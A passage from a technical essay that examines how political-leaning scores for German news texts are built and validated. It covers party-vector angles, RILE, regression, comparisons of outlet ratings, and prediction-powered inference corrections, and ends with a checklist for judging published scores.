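The Greens and Die Linke answered 2,111 of the same questions, with 1,530 identical, 284 partly different and 297 opposite answers. Partly different answers count as half, so the distance between the parties is (142 + 297) / 2,111 = 0.208. The Greens and the FDP answered 2,249 of the same questions, with 828 identical, 383 partly different and 1,038 opposite answers, which gives a distance of 0.547. Every question counts equally, however important it is.

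The Greens' angle depends on how these two distances compare:

$$\theta_{\text{Greens}} = -90^\circ \times \frac{d_{\text{Greens, FDP}}}{d_{\text{Greens, FDP}} + d_{\text{Greens, Linke}}} = -90^\circ \times \frac{0.547}{0.547 + 0.208} = -65.2^\circ$$

A party that always agreed with the FDP would be at 0°, and one that always agreed with Die Linke would be at −90°. The same calculation puts the SPD at −53.9°. For the CDU/CSU, the AfD replaces Die Linke and the sign is positive, which gives 37.9°.

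### The family-policy sentence, step by step

Each party vector has a horizontal part, $\sin\theta$, and a vertical part, $\cos\theta$. Schneider and colleagues multiply both by the party's probability $p_i$ and add up the results:

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_i p_i\,(\sin\theta_i,\ \cos\theta_i)$$

The score is the angle of this sum, measured from the vertical and divided by 90°. The table shows the calculation for the sentence about good nurseries, all-day schools and flexible work, using the published probabilities.

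| Party | Angle | Probability | Horizontal part | Vertical part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke | −90.0° | 0.031 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Greens | −65.2° | 0.281 | −0.25 | 0.12 |
| SPD | −53.9° | 0.274 | −0.22 | 0.16 |
| FDP | 0.0° | 0.451 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| CDU/CSU | 37.9° | 0.070 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| AfD | 90.0° | 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | | −0.46 | 0.79 |

The sum points about 30.5° to the left of vertical, so the score is −30.5 / 90, or about −0.34. Schneider and colleagues report a much shorter sum, (−0.159, 0.277), and a score of −0.332. The score depends only on the sum's direction, not its length, and the two directions are less than one degree apart.

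The FDP is the most probable party. Its vector points straight up, neither left nor right, so it keeps the score near the middle. Without the FDP, the other five probabilities would give a score of −0.60.

A simpler method is to average the six angles, weighted by probability, and divide by 90°. For this sentence, this gives −0.33, almost the same as the half-circle score. The two methods differ more when parties from opposite ends of the scale approve of the same text.

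### The decisions behind the angles

The Wahl-O-Mat answers determine only three of the six angles, and even these depend on where the researchers put the other three parties. The FDP's place at 0° is the most debatable. Tangian (2025), in *Analysis of the 2025 Bundestag elections. Part 4 of 4*, lists the parties' answers to the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements. Applying the distance formula to these answers puts the FDP 0.66 from Die Linke and 0.38 from the AfD. If the researchers had used these distances to place the FDP between the two outer parties, it would be at about 24° instead of 0°.

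Other evidence also places the FDP right of the middle. Von Maydell (2024), in *Parteienpositionen*, calculated equivalent distances for 64 German elections from 2002 to 2024 and found the FDP particularly close to the CDU/CSU. The CDU would also be a disputed midpoint. It calls itself "die Mitte" (the center), according to *How do elites view ideology*, while researchers and much of the public consider it center-right. For readers who place the FDP right of the middle, a score of 0 also means slightly right of center.

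The researchers also have to decide which side of the FDP a party is on before they can calculate its angle. This is difficult for the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht (BSW), which split from Die Linke. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a far-left party with far-right cultural positions. In the 2025 answers, its distance is 0.32 to Die Linke, 0.50 to the FDP and 0.54 to the AfD. From these answers, the formula puts the BSW at −55°, next to the SPD, if the researchers assign it to the left, and at 43°, close to the CDU/CSU, if they assign it to the right.

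The angles also become outdated. Von Maydell found that the Greens, the SPD and Die Linke had moved away from the AfD over the years, while several of the more centrist parties had moved closer together. The published angles are based on elections up to 2021. Using the 2025 answers alone would barely move the Greens, to −66°, but would move the SPD from −54° to −64° and the CDU/CSU from 38° to 46°. With only 38 statements, a single changed answer can move a party by three or four degrees, so two or three answers could account for either shift. Tangian compared five federal elections, though, and found that the SPD moved between left and right more than any other major party.

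Errors of this size have only a modest effect on the score. With the 2025 angles, the family-policy sentence would score −0.37 instead of −0.34.

### Scores for simple test cases

The formula can be tested without a classifier by putting in invented probabilities. In the first five rows of the table, each party that would probably approve of the text has a probability of 0.8, and every other party has 0.05. The scores are new calculations, not results from Schneider and colleagues. The last column gives the weighted average of the angles for comparison.

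| Text | Parties approving | Half-circle score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a wealth tax | Die Linke, Greens, SPD | −0.74 | −0.70 |
| Against a wealth tax | FDP, CDU/CSU, AfD | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| For keeping the euro | All except the AfD | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| For military support for Ukraine | Greens, SPD, FDP, CDU/CSU | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| Against military support for Ukraine | Die Linke, AfD | −0.24 | −0.03 |
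| No information about leaning | All six equally likely | −0.24 | −0.15 |

The last row shows that a text that gives the classifier no information scores −0.24, left of center, because three of the parties are to the left of the FDP and only two are to the right. For such a text, a real classifier would probably return probabilities close to how often each party approved of texts in training, rather than six equal ones, so the exact score would depend on the training data.

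Neutral reports that score below 0 lower a newspaper's average. Suppose a conservative newspaper's opinionated articles average 0.40, but a quarter of its political articles are neutral reports. The newspaper's average would be 0.30 if the neutral reports scored 0, but it is 0.24 if they score −0.24. The politicalness filter does not remove these reports, because they are about politics.

The overall level of the probabilities does not affect the score either. Six probabilities of 0.01 give the same score as six of 0.9, although the first set means that no party is likely to approve of the text and the second that all six are. If Die Linke has a probability of 0.02 and every other party 0.005, the score is −0.62, which makes the text look clearly left-wing even though no party is likely to approve of it.

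Opposite views on the same question get scores at different distances from zero. A text for a wealth tax scores −0.74 and a text against it only 0.42, because the opponents include the FDP, which counts as the center. A debate in which both sides wrote equally often would therefore average −0.16.

### When the two ends of the scale cancel out

The vectors of Die Linke and the AfD point in exactly opposite directions. Suppose both parties have a probability of 0.8, the FDP has 0.05 and the others have 0. The Die Linke and AfD vectors cancel out, leaving only the FDP's small upward vector, so the score is 0. A text that appeals strongly to both ends of the spectrum therefore gets the same score as a perfectly centrist one.

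If the AfD's probability falls to 0.7, the sum becomes (−0.1, 0.05) and the score changes to −0.70. If Die Linke's falls to 0.7 instead, the score is 0.70. A small change in one probability, which could be noise, can move a text across most of the scale. When the AfD's probability falls, the weighted average of the angles changes only from 0 to −0.06, so it is far more stable here.

A builder can detect these cases from the length of the sum, which the formula discards. Dividing this length by the total of the six probabilities gives 1 if all the likely parties point in the same direction and 0 if they cancel out completely. The result is 0.82 for the family-policy sentence and 0.07 for the text that scores −0.70. The builder could leave out texts with very low values or report them separately.

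The problem would be much worse in a two-party system. With one party at −90° and the other at 90°, the sum has no vertical part, so every text would score −1 or 1 unless the two probabilities were equal. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that fine distinctions are harder to make with only two major parties, because there is no liberal segment between them. A version for the United States would need a third reference point or a different formula.

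### What arms deliveries reveal about a single axis

In the table of test cases, texts for and against military support for Ukraine both score −0.24, so the score alone does not show which position a text takes. The contributions of the two outer parties cancel out whether both parties approve or both reject, and the other four parties together always shift the score in the same direction.

The example follows the six parties' actual answers in the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat. In it, the pacifist Die Linke and the nationalist AfD give the same response for conflicting reasons. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) treats this kind of agreement between people with opposite views as a general measurement problem.

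The two parties are far apart overall. In Tangian's table, they gave the same yes-or-no answer to only three of the 38 statements, on Ukraine, referendums and tariffs, and their answers have a correlation of −0.8. It therefore makes sense to put them at opposite ends for most topics. But a newspaper that writes about Ukraine every day will have many articles on one of the exceptions.

Tangian arranged 27 parties by similarity, using the correlations between them, and found a shape like a horseshoe, with the far left and the far right approaching each other. On a horseshoe, the vectors of the outer parties would both point partly downward. If only those parties approved of a text, their vectors would add up to one pointing away from the centrist parties instead of canceling out. The half-circle can't represent this agreement because none of its vectors point downward.

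European integration causes a similar difficulty. Rovny and colleagues asked 609 political scientists to place 279 European parties, and by 2024 the correlation between the parties' economic positions and their positions on the EU was practically zero. A party's support for the EU is therefore almost no guide to its economic views. In the test cases, however, a text in favor of keeping the euro scores −0.40, mainly because the one party that objects is at the right-hand end. Someone who reads the score as an economic position would wrongly conclude that the text is moderately left-wing.

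A second score can separate some of these cases. *Modelling Cultural and Socio Economic Dimensions of Political Bias in German Tweets* uses a cultural and a socio-economic dimension instead of one left–right axis. This would help with parties such as the BSW, which is socio-economically left-wing but culturally right-wing. It might not help with arms deliveries, which fit neither dimension neatly.

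### Right minus left

The half-circle needs a classifier that recognizes several parties. If the classifier has only the classes left, center and right, the simplest score is the probability of right minus the probability of left:

$$s = p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{left}}$$

The score is an average of −1 for left, 0 for center and 1 for right, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. A text with probabilities of 0.7 for left, 0.2 for center and 0.1 for right scores −0.6. The score changes smoothly as the probabilities change. A neutral text scores close to 0 if the classifier gives center a high probability.

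But a text also scores 0 if left and right each have a probability of 0.5. The classifier then gives the center no probability and rates the two sides as equally likely. Without a center class, it has to divide the probability for every neutral text between left and right, and the split may depend on the topic or on a few incidental words.

The score also reflects the classifier's certainty more than how far left or right the text is. A mildly left-wing text full of typical party phrases might score −0.95, while a radical left-wing text in unusual language might score only −0.4. The half-circle has this problem too, but because it uses six parties, it can at least distinguish a text that appeals to the SPD from one that appeals only to Die Linke.

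### Counting left and right sentences

The Manifesto Project's RILE scale needs no probabilities, only a label of right, left or other for each sentence:

$$\text{RILE} = \frac{R - L}{R + L + O}$$

where $R$, $L$ and $O$ are the numbers of sentences with each label. Suppose a manifesto has 1,000 sentences, of which 250 are left, 150 are right and 600 are other. Its score is (150 − 250) / 1,000 = −0.10.

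Neutral sentences increase the denominator and pull the score toward 0. The manifesto would score −0.20 if it had the same left and right sentences but only 100 neutral ones. This makes some sense for a manifesto, since a party that devotes a larger share of its program to left-wing demands arguably considers them more important. But a news article may contain many names, dates and background details, so a longer report could seem more moderate than a short one with the same slant.

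A score near 0 can mean that left and right sentences balance or that nearly all sentences are neutral. Nikolaev and colleagues mention both possibilities and say that mostly neutral party programs are rare. Mostly neutral news articles are probably much more common, so anyone who uses RILE on news should report the share of neutral sentences next to the score.

Classification errors also pull the score toward 0. Golub and Padó's models misclassified more than 30% of the left and right sentences, partly because "other" was by far the most common label in training. If a classifier labels 30% of the left and 30% of the right sentences in the example as "other", the score shrinks from −0.10 to −0.07. The direction is still correct, but the party looks more moderate than it is.

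RILE is of little use for single sentences because each can only score −1, 0 or 1. A coder might assign the family-policy sentence to the expansion of education or social services, both left-wing categories, which would give it a score of −1. RILE also counts peace and negative mentions of the military as left-wing, so objecting to arms deliveries in these terms in an AfD manifesto would move the party's score to the left.

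### Predicting the number directly

In direct regression, the model learns to predict the score itself rather than classes. This requires training texts with numerical scores, which Nikolaev and colleagues derived from the Manifesto Project's hand-coded sentences. Their models couldn't process a whole manifesto at once, so they divided each one into chunks, calculated a RILE score for every chunk and trained the models to predict it. A manifesto's score is the average of its chunks' scores.

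Dividing the manifestos into chunks lost very little information, as the averages of the hand-coded chunk scores had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with the scores of whole manifestos. The better of two regression models reached a rank correlation of only 0.71 on later manifestos, compared with up to 0.90 for classifying sentences and counting them. Golub and Padó later trained the same regression model to reach 0.84, slightly below the 0.88 they got from counting sentences. Regression has the practical advantage that nobody has to divide the text into separate statements first.

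Nikolaev and colleagues also worried that a regression model might learn accidental connections between a text's wording and its score. These are harder to detect than a sentence classifier's errors, which a researcher can find by reading the labeled sentences one by one.

Regression models usually learn by reducing the squared difference between predicted and correct scores, which makes their predictions bunch toward the middle. Suppose a text is equally likely to have a correct score of −0.6 or 0.6. Predicting 0 gives a squared error of 0.36 either way. Predicting −0.6 gives an error of 0 half the time and 1.44 the other half, for an average of 0.72. The model therefore learns to predict 0. Golub and Padó also observed this bunching.

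For the same reason, a text with no clues to its leaning gets roughly the average score of the training texts. If most of the training texts are left-wing, this average is below 0, and neutral texts look slightly left-wing. A balanced training set avoids this. The half-circle's bias toward −0.24 is harder to remove because it comes from the angles.

### Why no text can go beyond the outermost parties

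On the half-circle, Die Linke and the AfD are the ends of the scale. Probabilities are never negative, so each party can only pull the sum toward its own direction, and no combination of the six vectors can point further left than Die Linke or further right than the AfD. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the scale cannot distinguish more extreme positions from those two parties' positions. A text calling for the abolition of all private property could score no lower than −1, the same score as a text that only Die Linke would approve of.

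Most texts score well inside these limits. If Die Linke, the Greens and the SPD all have the same probability and the other parties have 0, the score is −0.77. A text gets closer to −1 only when the Greens and the SPD are unlikely to approve of it. A score near either end therefore shows that one party stands alone on an issue, which does not always mean that its position is radical.

The limits also explain why Schneider and colleagues kept the two outer vectors fixed when they later adjusted the others to fit newspaper ratings. If they had moved Die Linke to −80°, for example, no text could have scored below −0.89.

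The other three methods also have limits at −1 and 1, but a score at either limit means something different for each. Right minus left reaches −1 when the classifier is certain that a text is left-wing, however moderate the text is. RILE reaches −1 when every sentence is left-wing. The regression models of Nikolaev and colleagues and of Golub and Padó use a function that keeps every prediction between −1 and 1, and training with squared error does little to push predictions beyond the most extreme training labels. To separate radical texts from those of the outermost parties, a builder would need training texts more extreme than those parties' texts and a scale with room for them.

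## Checking that the score measures political leaning

Schneider and colleagues set aside 20% of their speeches and Wahl-O-Mat statements for testing. Their best model, DeBERTa-large, reached an F1 of 0.84, so it can predict fairly well which parties approved of a text. This does not yet show that a score built from these predictions measures political leaning, because the test labels come from the same applause and questionnaires as the training labels. A model that has learned the faults of the training labels will also do well on the test set. Hirst and colleagues' Canadian classifier, for example, identified members' parties almost perfectly within one parliament but failed after the government changed.

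### Rewritten texts on both sides of the split

The F1 of 0.84 may also be too high as a measure of in-domain performance. Schneider and colleagues do not say whether they split the data before or after Llama rewrote each text in different registers. Their combined dataset has 570,416 texts, the sum of 536,419 rewrites, 32,246 original speeches and 1,751 original statements, so originals and rewrites ended up in one pool.

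If the researchers drew the test set at random from this pool, almost every test text has another version of itself in the training data. With six versions of a text, the chance that the other five all landed in the test set too is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the researchers split the originals first, this isn't a problem. Until they say which they did, the 0.84 is best read as an upper limit.

### Face, convergent and discriminant validity

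Validity is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Researchers usually divide it into several properties, which need separate tests.

A score has face validity if its results look right to people who know the subject. To test this, researchers can sort a few thousand articles by score, remove the names of outlets and authors, and ask readers to describe the 50 lowest, the 50 highest and the 50 closest to 0. If the highest-scoring articles are mostly crime reports, the score is probably picking up topic rather than political leaning.

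Schneider and colleagues offer some evidence of this kind. They expect tweets below −0.9 to call for a single public health system and an end to weapons exports, and tweets above 0.9 to describe climate change as a business model. That looks right, although they chose the examples themselves. They also report that their Gemma-2-9B classifier clearly failed on "Property is theft", a slogan of the 19th-century anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, which it scored at 0.78, far to the right. They suggest that the model never learned who would agree with such statements because the Bundestag does not debate them.

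Convergent validity means that the score agrees with measures of political leaning obtained in other ways. The best test compares the score with the judgments of people who have read the same texts. Comparing each outlet's average score with a rating of that outlet is a weaker test.

A score has discriminant validity if it does not track things it is not meant to measure, such as tone or topic. One way to test this is to take articles that readers have all placed near the center and check whether the score still depends on how harshly they criticize the government. If the critical articles average 0.20 and the friendly ones −0.20, the score partly measures opposition to the government. The articles should come from before and after a change of government, since criticism of a conservative minister may push the score in the opposite direction from criticism of a left-wing one.

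Schneider and colleagues report no test of discriminant validity, although the applause in their training data depends partly on who governs. High convergent validity would not rule out that the score measures hostility to the government rather than political leaning. Right-wing outlets probably criticized the Scholz government more than center-left ones did, so a measure of that hostility alone might also correlate with the outlets' ratings.

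### Thirteen models and 33 outlets

The researchers tested convergent validity on German newspapers, broadcasters and news websites. On the rating website Medienkompass.org, 1,148 participants had rated 39 outlets from 1 (extreme left) to 7 (extreme right). The researchers were able to collect about 10 million articles from 33 of these outlets. They averaged the scores of each outlet's political articles and compared the average with the outlet's rating, converted to a scale from −1 to 1. A rating of $x$ becomes $(x-4)/3$, so the tabloid *Bild*, rated 5.2, has a reference score of 0.4.

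The table compares in-domain F1 with the MAE on the outlets. The last column gives the MAE after the researchers adjusted the party vectors to fit the outlets' ratings. The bottom row is a new calculation from the published ratings, for a rule that gives every outlet the average rating regardless of its articles.

| Model | In-domain F1 | Outlet MAE | Outlet MAE after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
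| DeBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.197 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | 0.186 | 0.172 |
| EuroBERT-610M | 0.79 | 0.419 | 0.304 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.75 | 0.185 | 0.172 |
| GottBERT-large | 0.74 | 0.225 | 0.208 |
| GBERT-large | 0.73 | 0.196 | 0.192 |
| EuroBERT-210M | 0.73 | 0.304 | 0.299 |
| GELECTRA-large | 0.72 | 0.211 | 0.202 |
| EuroBERT-2.1B | 0.72 | 0.305 | 0.307 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.71 | 0.225 | 0.218 |
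| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.250 | 0.248 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.69 | 0.209 | 0.183 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.69 | 0.371 | 0.287 |
| Average rating for every outlet | – | 0.297 | – |

Before the adjustment, the best model, Gemma-2-2B, has an error of 0.185, 38% below that of the rule. Nine of the 13 models beat the rule. EuroBERT-610M does not, despite having the third-highest in-domain F1, and its outlet error is the largest of all. The models' rankings by F1 and by outlet error have a correlation of only 0.37, so a builder who chose a model by its F1 could easily have picked one that does worse than the rule on newspapers.

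The differences among the leading models are too small to mean much. With 33 outlets, the error of Gemma-2-2B has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.23, calculated from its published absolute and squared errors. DeBERTa-large's error of 0.197 is well inside that interval, and Schneider and colleagues note that much smaller models do not seem to differ significantly from Gemma-2-2B, the winner. Gemma-2-9B had a lower mean squared error than Gemma-2-2B before the adjustment (0.047 against 0.053), although the researchers write that Gemma-2-2B had the lowest error on every measure. The comparison was also uneven, because they trained DeBERTa-large several times to find its best settings but did not do this for the larger models, which would have taken too long.

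The paper attributes the success of the two Gemma-2 models to their training, in which Google had them imitate a larger model. That is possible, but the 13 models also differ in size, design and training texts, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Size alone explains little, since the correlation between the number of parameters and the error is about −0.25.

### How good is an error of 0.185?

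The MAE alone does not show whether the classifier puts the outlets in the right order. A rank correlation would, but it requires the average score of each outlet, and Schneider and colleagues publish only the errors over all 33. Their mean squared error does at least set a lower limit for the ordinary correlation $r$ between scores and ratings. If the ratings have a variance of $s^2$, even the best straight-line adjustment of the scores cannot bring the squared error below $s^2(1-r^2)$. It follows that

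$$r^2 \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{s^2} = 1 - \frac{0.053}{0.122} = 0.57$$

so the correlation for Gemma-2-2B is at least 0.75. The model never saw a newspaper article labeled with its outlet's leaning, which makes this a respectable result. Something it learned from parliament and party questionnaires does carry over to the press.

The result is less impressive when compared with what an ordinary newspaper reader knows. A reader who could only sort the 33 outlets into left (rated up to 3.1), middle (3.4 to 4.5) and right (4.8 and above), and scored them −0.5, 0 and 0.5, would have an MAE of 0.122. The cutoffs come from the ratings themselves, so a real reader would make some mistakes, but their MAE could rise by half and still be below 0.185.

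The middle group has 15 outlets, including most of the best-known ones, such as *Spiegel*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Zeit* and *FAZ*. Giving all 15 a 0 produces an MAE of only 0.127, and it is unclear whether the classifier does better than that on them. Most of its advantage over the rule in the table could come from recognizing that *junge Welt* is far left and *Junge Freiheit* far right. An average error of 0.185 gives no assurance that the classifier can tell whether *Spiegel* leans further left than *Zeit*, since their ratings differ by only 0.03.

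### Adjusting the scale to the test data

After this test, Schneider and colleagues moved the party vectors to bring the outlet averages closer to the ratings. They kept the vectors for Die Linke and the AfD fixed and let the other four shift by up to 0.25, which turns a vector by at most 14°. They adjusted the vectors separately for each model. The error of Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.185 to 0.172.

The abstract gives the lower figure, 0.172, which the researchers also express as an error of 8.58% of the scale's full length of 2. By that measure, giving every outlet the average rating has an error of 14.9%. But the researchers used the same 33 outlets to adjust the vectors and to measure the error, so 0.172 measures how closely the vectors fit outlets whose ratings were already known. The error on a new outlet could be higher. Even 0.185 slightly understates the error, because it is the lowest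 of 13 results on the same outlets.

The adjustment fitted eight numbers, two coordinates for each of four vectors, to 33 ratings. A less biased estimate of the error would take little computation: adjust the vectors on 32 outlets, measure the error on the remaining one, and repeat this for every outlet. The adjustment also raised the error of EuroBERT-2.1B from 0.305 to 0.307. The procedure could have left the vectors unchanged, so it cannot have found the best fit for that model.

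The adjustment moved the Greens left and the FDP and the CDU/CSU right. The parties' 2025 questionnaire answers also put the FDP to the right of the middle, and moving it there counteracts the tendency of uninformative texts to score below 0. So the adjustment may well have corrected a real fault in the scale. To keep that correction, a builder can place the FDP using questionnaire answers and save the newspapers for the test.

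### Did the raters judge the articles or the brand?

Participants on Medienkompass.org rated outlets, not individual texts. Many people know that *junge Welt* is a Marxist paper without having read an issue, and someone who rates *Bild* may be thinking of its front pages and best-known columnists rather than its thousands of short news reports. If the ratings reflect such impressions, the reference score measures reputation, and a classifier that classified every article correctly would still show an error when compared with it.

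Schneider and colleagues checked the ratings against two other sources. The correlation with Media Bias/Fact Check's numerical scores was 0.90, but only nine outlets had both, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.98. When they converted that website's verbal labels into ranks, they could compare 19 outlets, and the correlation rose to 0.95. But both websites may simply reflect the same reputations, so their agreement does not answer the objection.

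The other source, *Fehlt da was?* (Maurer, Kruschinski and Jost, 2024), is better evidence. Nine trained coders read 9,389 articles and broadcast items about German politics, published by 47 outlets between April and June 2023. They placed each item on two five-point scales, one from welfare state to free market and one from liberal-progressive to conservative-authoritarian. They judged the position the item conveyed as a whole, whether it came from the journalist or from someone quoted. On 50 items that all nine coded, agreement was between 0.79 and 0.91, depending on the category.

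The outlet averages from this study correlate at 0.95 with the Medienkompass ratings across 21 outlets. Four of these are small partisan outlets that Maurer and colleagues included only to mark the ends of the spectrum. Extreme cases tend to raise a correlation, but without these four it is still 0.91. Coders who read the articles therefore put the outlets in much the same order as the public does. This answers much of the objection, but not all of it, because the coders may have known which outlet they were reading.

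### Same order, different positions

A constant shift in the scores affects the MAE but not the correlation. The table gives three sets of ratings, all on the scale from −1 to 1, for the only seven of the 33 tested outlets that have all three. The coders' ratings are averages of the two five-point scales, with the midpoint set to 0.

| Outlet | Medienkompass participants | Trained coders | Media Bias/Fact Check |
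|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | −0.17 | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| Bayerischer Rundfunk | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| *FAZ* | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.34 |
| *Welt* | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| *Focus* | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| *Bild* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| *Tichys Einblick* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

The participants placed the *FAZ* right of center, while the coders placed it left of center. Of the 21 tested outlets that both groups rated, the coders placed 20 further left than the participants did. The average difference across all 21 is 0.18, about the same as the classifier's error.

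Schneider and colleagues claim that their models match public opinion polls, and Gemma-2-2B is about as close to the public's ratings as the trained coders are. But the coders differ from the public largely by a constant shift, and adding 0.175 to each of their ratings reduces the average difference to 0.08. Checking whether the same is true of the classifier would require its average rating for each outlet. Comparisons between newspapers are much safer than its error of 0.185 suggests if most of that error is a constant shift, but not if it varies from outlet to outlet.

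Part of the shift probably comes from different definitions of the middle. On Medienkompass.org, a 4 stands for minimal party affiliation. The coders used the midpoint for ambivalent articles, and the classifier's 0 is the position of the FDP. The Medienkompass scale also assigns fake news and conspiracy theories to both extremes, so an unreliable outlet can be rated as more extreme than its politics are. A builder who uses these ratings should report a correlation along with the MAE, because the correlation does not depend on where the zero is on each scale.

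### A good outlet average and a single article

Suppose half of a newspaper's political articles are opinion pieces that should score 0.80 and the other half are neutral reports that should score 0. One classifier gives every article its correct score. Another gives every article 0.40, perhaps because it responds to a phrase the newspaper uses in every article. Both get the newspaper's average right, but the second is wrong by 0.40 on every article.

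The newspaper test cannot distinguish these classifiers, because nobody had scored the individual German articles by hand. The 0.185 is therefore evidence about outlets with thousands of articles, but it gives no reason to trust the score of any single article. The mixture in the example is also realistic, since more than half of the articles from the clearly liberal Huffington Post in the American BASIL dataset were centrist.

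A builder can test the classifier by having readers score 20 articles from each of ten outlets without seeing the source. Subtracting each outlet's mean from both the readers' scores and the classifier's scores removes the differences between outlets. If the adjusted scores still correlate, the classifier can tell an outlet's left-leaning articles from its right-leaning ones. The items coded by Maurer and colleagues could be used for this test in German if their texts are available.

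Schneider and colleagues also suggest tracking a newspaper or topic with a rolling score over a day or a week. This use falls between the two cases. If the errors for single articles have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of five articles still has a random error of 0.22, so most of the daily movement in a small website's score would be noise.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

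The error in an article's score has a systematic part $b$, which is the same for all articles of a kind, and a random part that differs from one article to the next. If the random part has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $n$ articles is off by

$$b \ \pm\ \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the random part of the error shrinks to 0.05 for 100 articles and to 0.005 for 10,000, but the systematic part does not change.

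Even the smallest collection in the German test, from the magazine *Compact*, has 11,800 articles. If only 1,000 of them were political, the random error would be only 0.016. Almost all of the 0.185 must therefore be systematic error, either in the classifier or in the ratings, and collecting more articles would not reduce it.

Golub and Padó's manifesto scores show the same thing. They are too close to 0, and combining all of a manifesto's sentences does not correct this. The high rank correlation does not reveal the error because it measures only whether the manifestos are in the right order.

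A systematic error in the classifier cancels out when comparing two newspapers if it is the same for both. Researchers often assume that it is, but they need to check. If one newspaper prints more neutral reports or more interviews than the other, the error may differ between them, and the difference between their average scores will then partly reflect the mix of articles.

### Correcting the average with a hand-labeled sample

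A few hundred articles that people have scored by hand are enough to estimate the systematic error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this, which gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating policies with additional data, gives the formula for an average:

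$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

Here $f(X)$ is the classifier's score for an article and $Y$ is the score given by hand. The first term is the classifier's average score over all $N$ articles. The second term is the average difference between the hand score and the classifier's score in the sample of $n$ articles.

Suppose the classifier's average over 10,000 articles is −0.10. On 200 articles drawn at random from the same collection, its average is −0.08, while readers arrive at −0.02. The classifier is too far left by 0.06, so the corrected average is

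$$-0.10 + \big(-0.02 - (-0.08)\big) = -0.04$$

The confidence interval matters as much as the correction. In a hypothetical example, the classifier's scores have a standard deviation of 0.40, the hand scores have one of 0.45, and the differences between the two have one of 0.25.

| Method | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only, 10,000 articles | −0.10 | −0.11 to −0.09 |
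| Hand scores only, 200 articles | −0.02 | −0.08 to 0.04 |
| Corrected average | −0.04 | −0.08 to 0.00 |

The classifier's scores alone give a very narrow interval in the wrong place, because the usual calculation assumes they have no systematic error. The hand scores alone avoid this problem, but with only 200 of them the interval is wide. The corrected average keeps the accuracy of the hand scores and gains precision from the other articles. The upper end of its interval is just below 0 before rounding, so under these assumptions the collection leans slightly left.

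The gain in precision depends on the classifier. If the differences vary more than the hand scores, the corrected average is less precise than the average of the hand scores alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by using the data to choose a weight $\lambda$ for the predictions. At 0, the method uses only the hand scores, and at 1 it is the formula above. In the example, a weight of 0.5 gives −0.03.

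The readers must score a random sample of the collection under study. The classifier's systematic error can be quite different on 200 articles from another newspaper, or on 200 chosen because they looked interesting. The classifier also must not have been trained on the sampled articles, because it would fit them unusually well and the correction would come out too small. A builder who has only one small hand-labeled set and also needs it for training can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which trains several models on different parts of the set and calculates each correction on the part that the model has not seen. Zrnic and Candès found that this uses the labels more efficiently than reserving one portion for training.

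Design-based supervised learning, a closely related approach, suits samples in which some articles had a better chance of selection than others. A researcher might, for instance, hand-score a larger share of the articles from a small website. Each article gets a corrected value

$$\tilde Y_i = f(X_i) + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the chance that the researcher selected the article, and $R_i$ is 1 if it is in the sample and 0 if not. Articles outside the sample keep the classifier's score. With 200 out of 10,000 articles, $\pi$ is 0.02, so every difference in the sample counts 50 times. An article that the classifier puts at −0.30 and readers at −0.25 gets a corrected value of 2.20. That number is meaningless as a leaning, but averages of such values are right, and a researcher can also use them in a regression, for example to test whether a newspaper's leaning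 changed under a new owner.

The correction fixes averages but does not change the scores of individual articles. It also relies on the hand scores being correct, so if all the readers share a bias, the corrected average will have it too. A reasonable precaution is to use several readers with different politics and hide the outlet's name from them.

Comparing newspapers requires a separate sample for each. With the standard deviation of 0.25 assumed above, readers have to score about 96 articles to estimate one newspaper's systematic error to within 0.05. For all 33 German outlets, they have to score roughly 3,200, about a third of the number that nine coders handled for Maurer and colleagues in half a year. That is a lot of work, but far less than scoring 10 million articles by hand.

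### A checklist for published scores

- Find out which recorded fact supplied the labels, and what other than leaning could have produced it.
- Look for a test in which readers scored the same texts without knowing the source. A high F1 on held-out proxy labels is no substitute.
- Check that all versions of a text, and all texts from one source, were on the same side of the split between training and test data.
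- Compare the error with that of giving every outlet the average rating. If the paper does not report this baseline, calculate it from the ratings.
- If the researchers used the reference ratings to choose a model or adjust the scale, rely on the figure from before the adjustment, and remember that the best of many models looks better than it is.
- See whether the reference ratings agree with other sources in their positions as well as their order, and how many outlets that comparison covers.
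- Ask what a 0 means on each scale, and what score a neutral text gets.
- Look for evidence that the score stays the same when only the tone, the topic or the governing party changes.
- Match the claim to the test. Results for whole outlets do not support statements about single articles.
- For any reported average, look for a correction from a random hand-labeled sample, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty of that correction.

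## Short posts, quotations and satire

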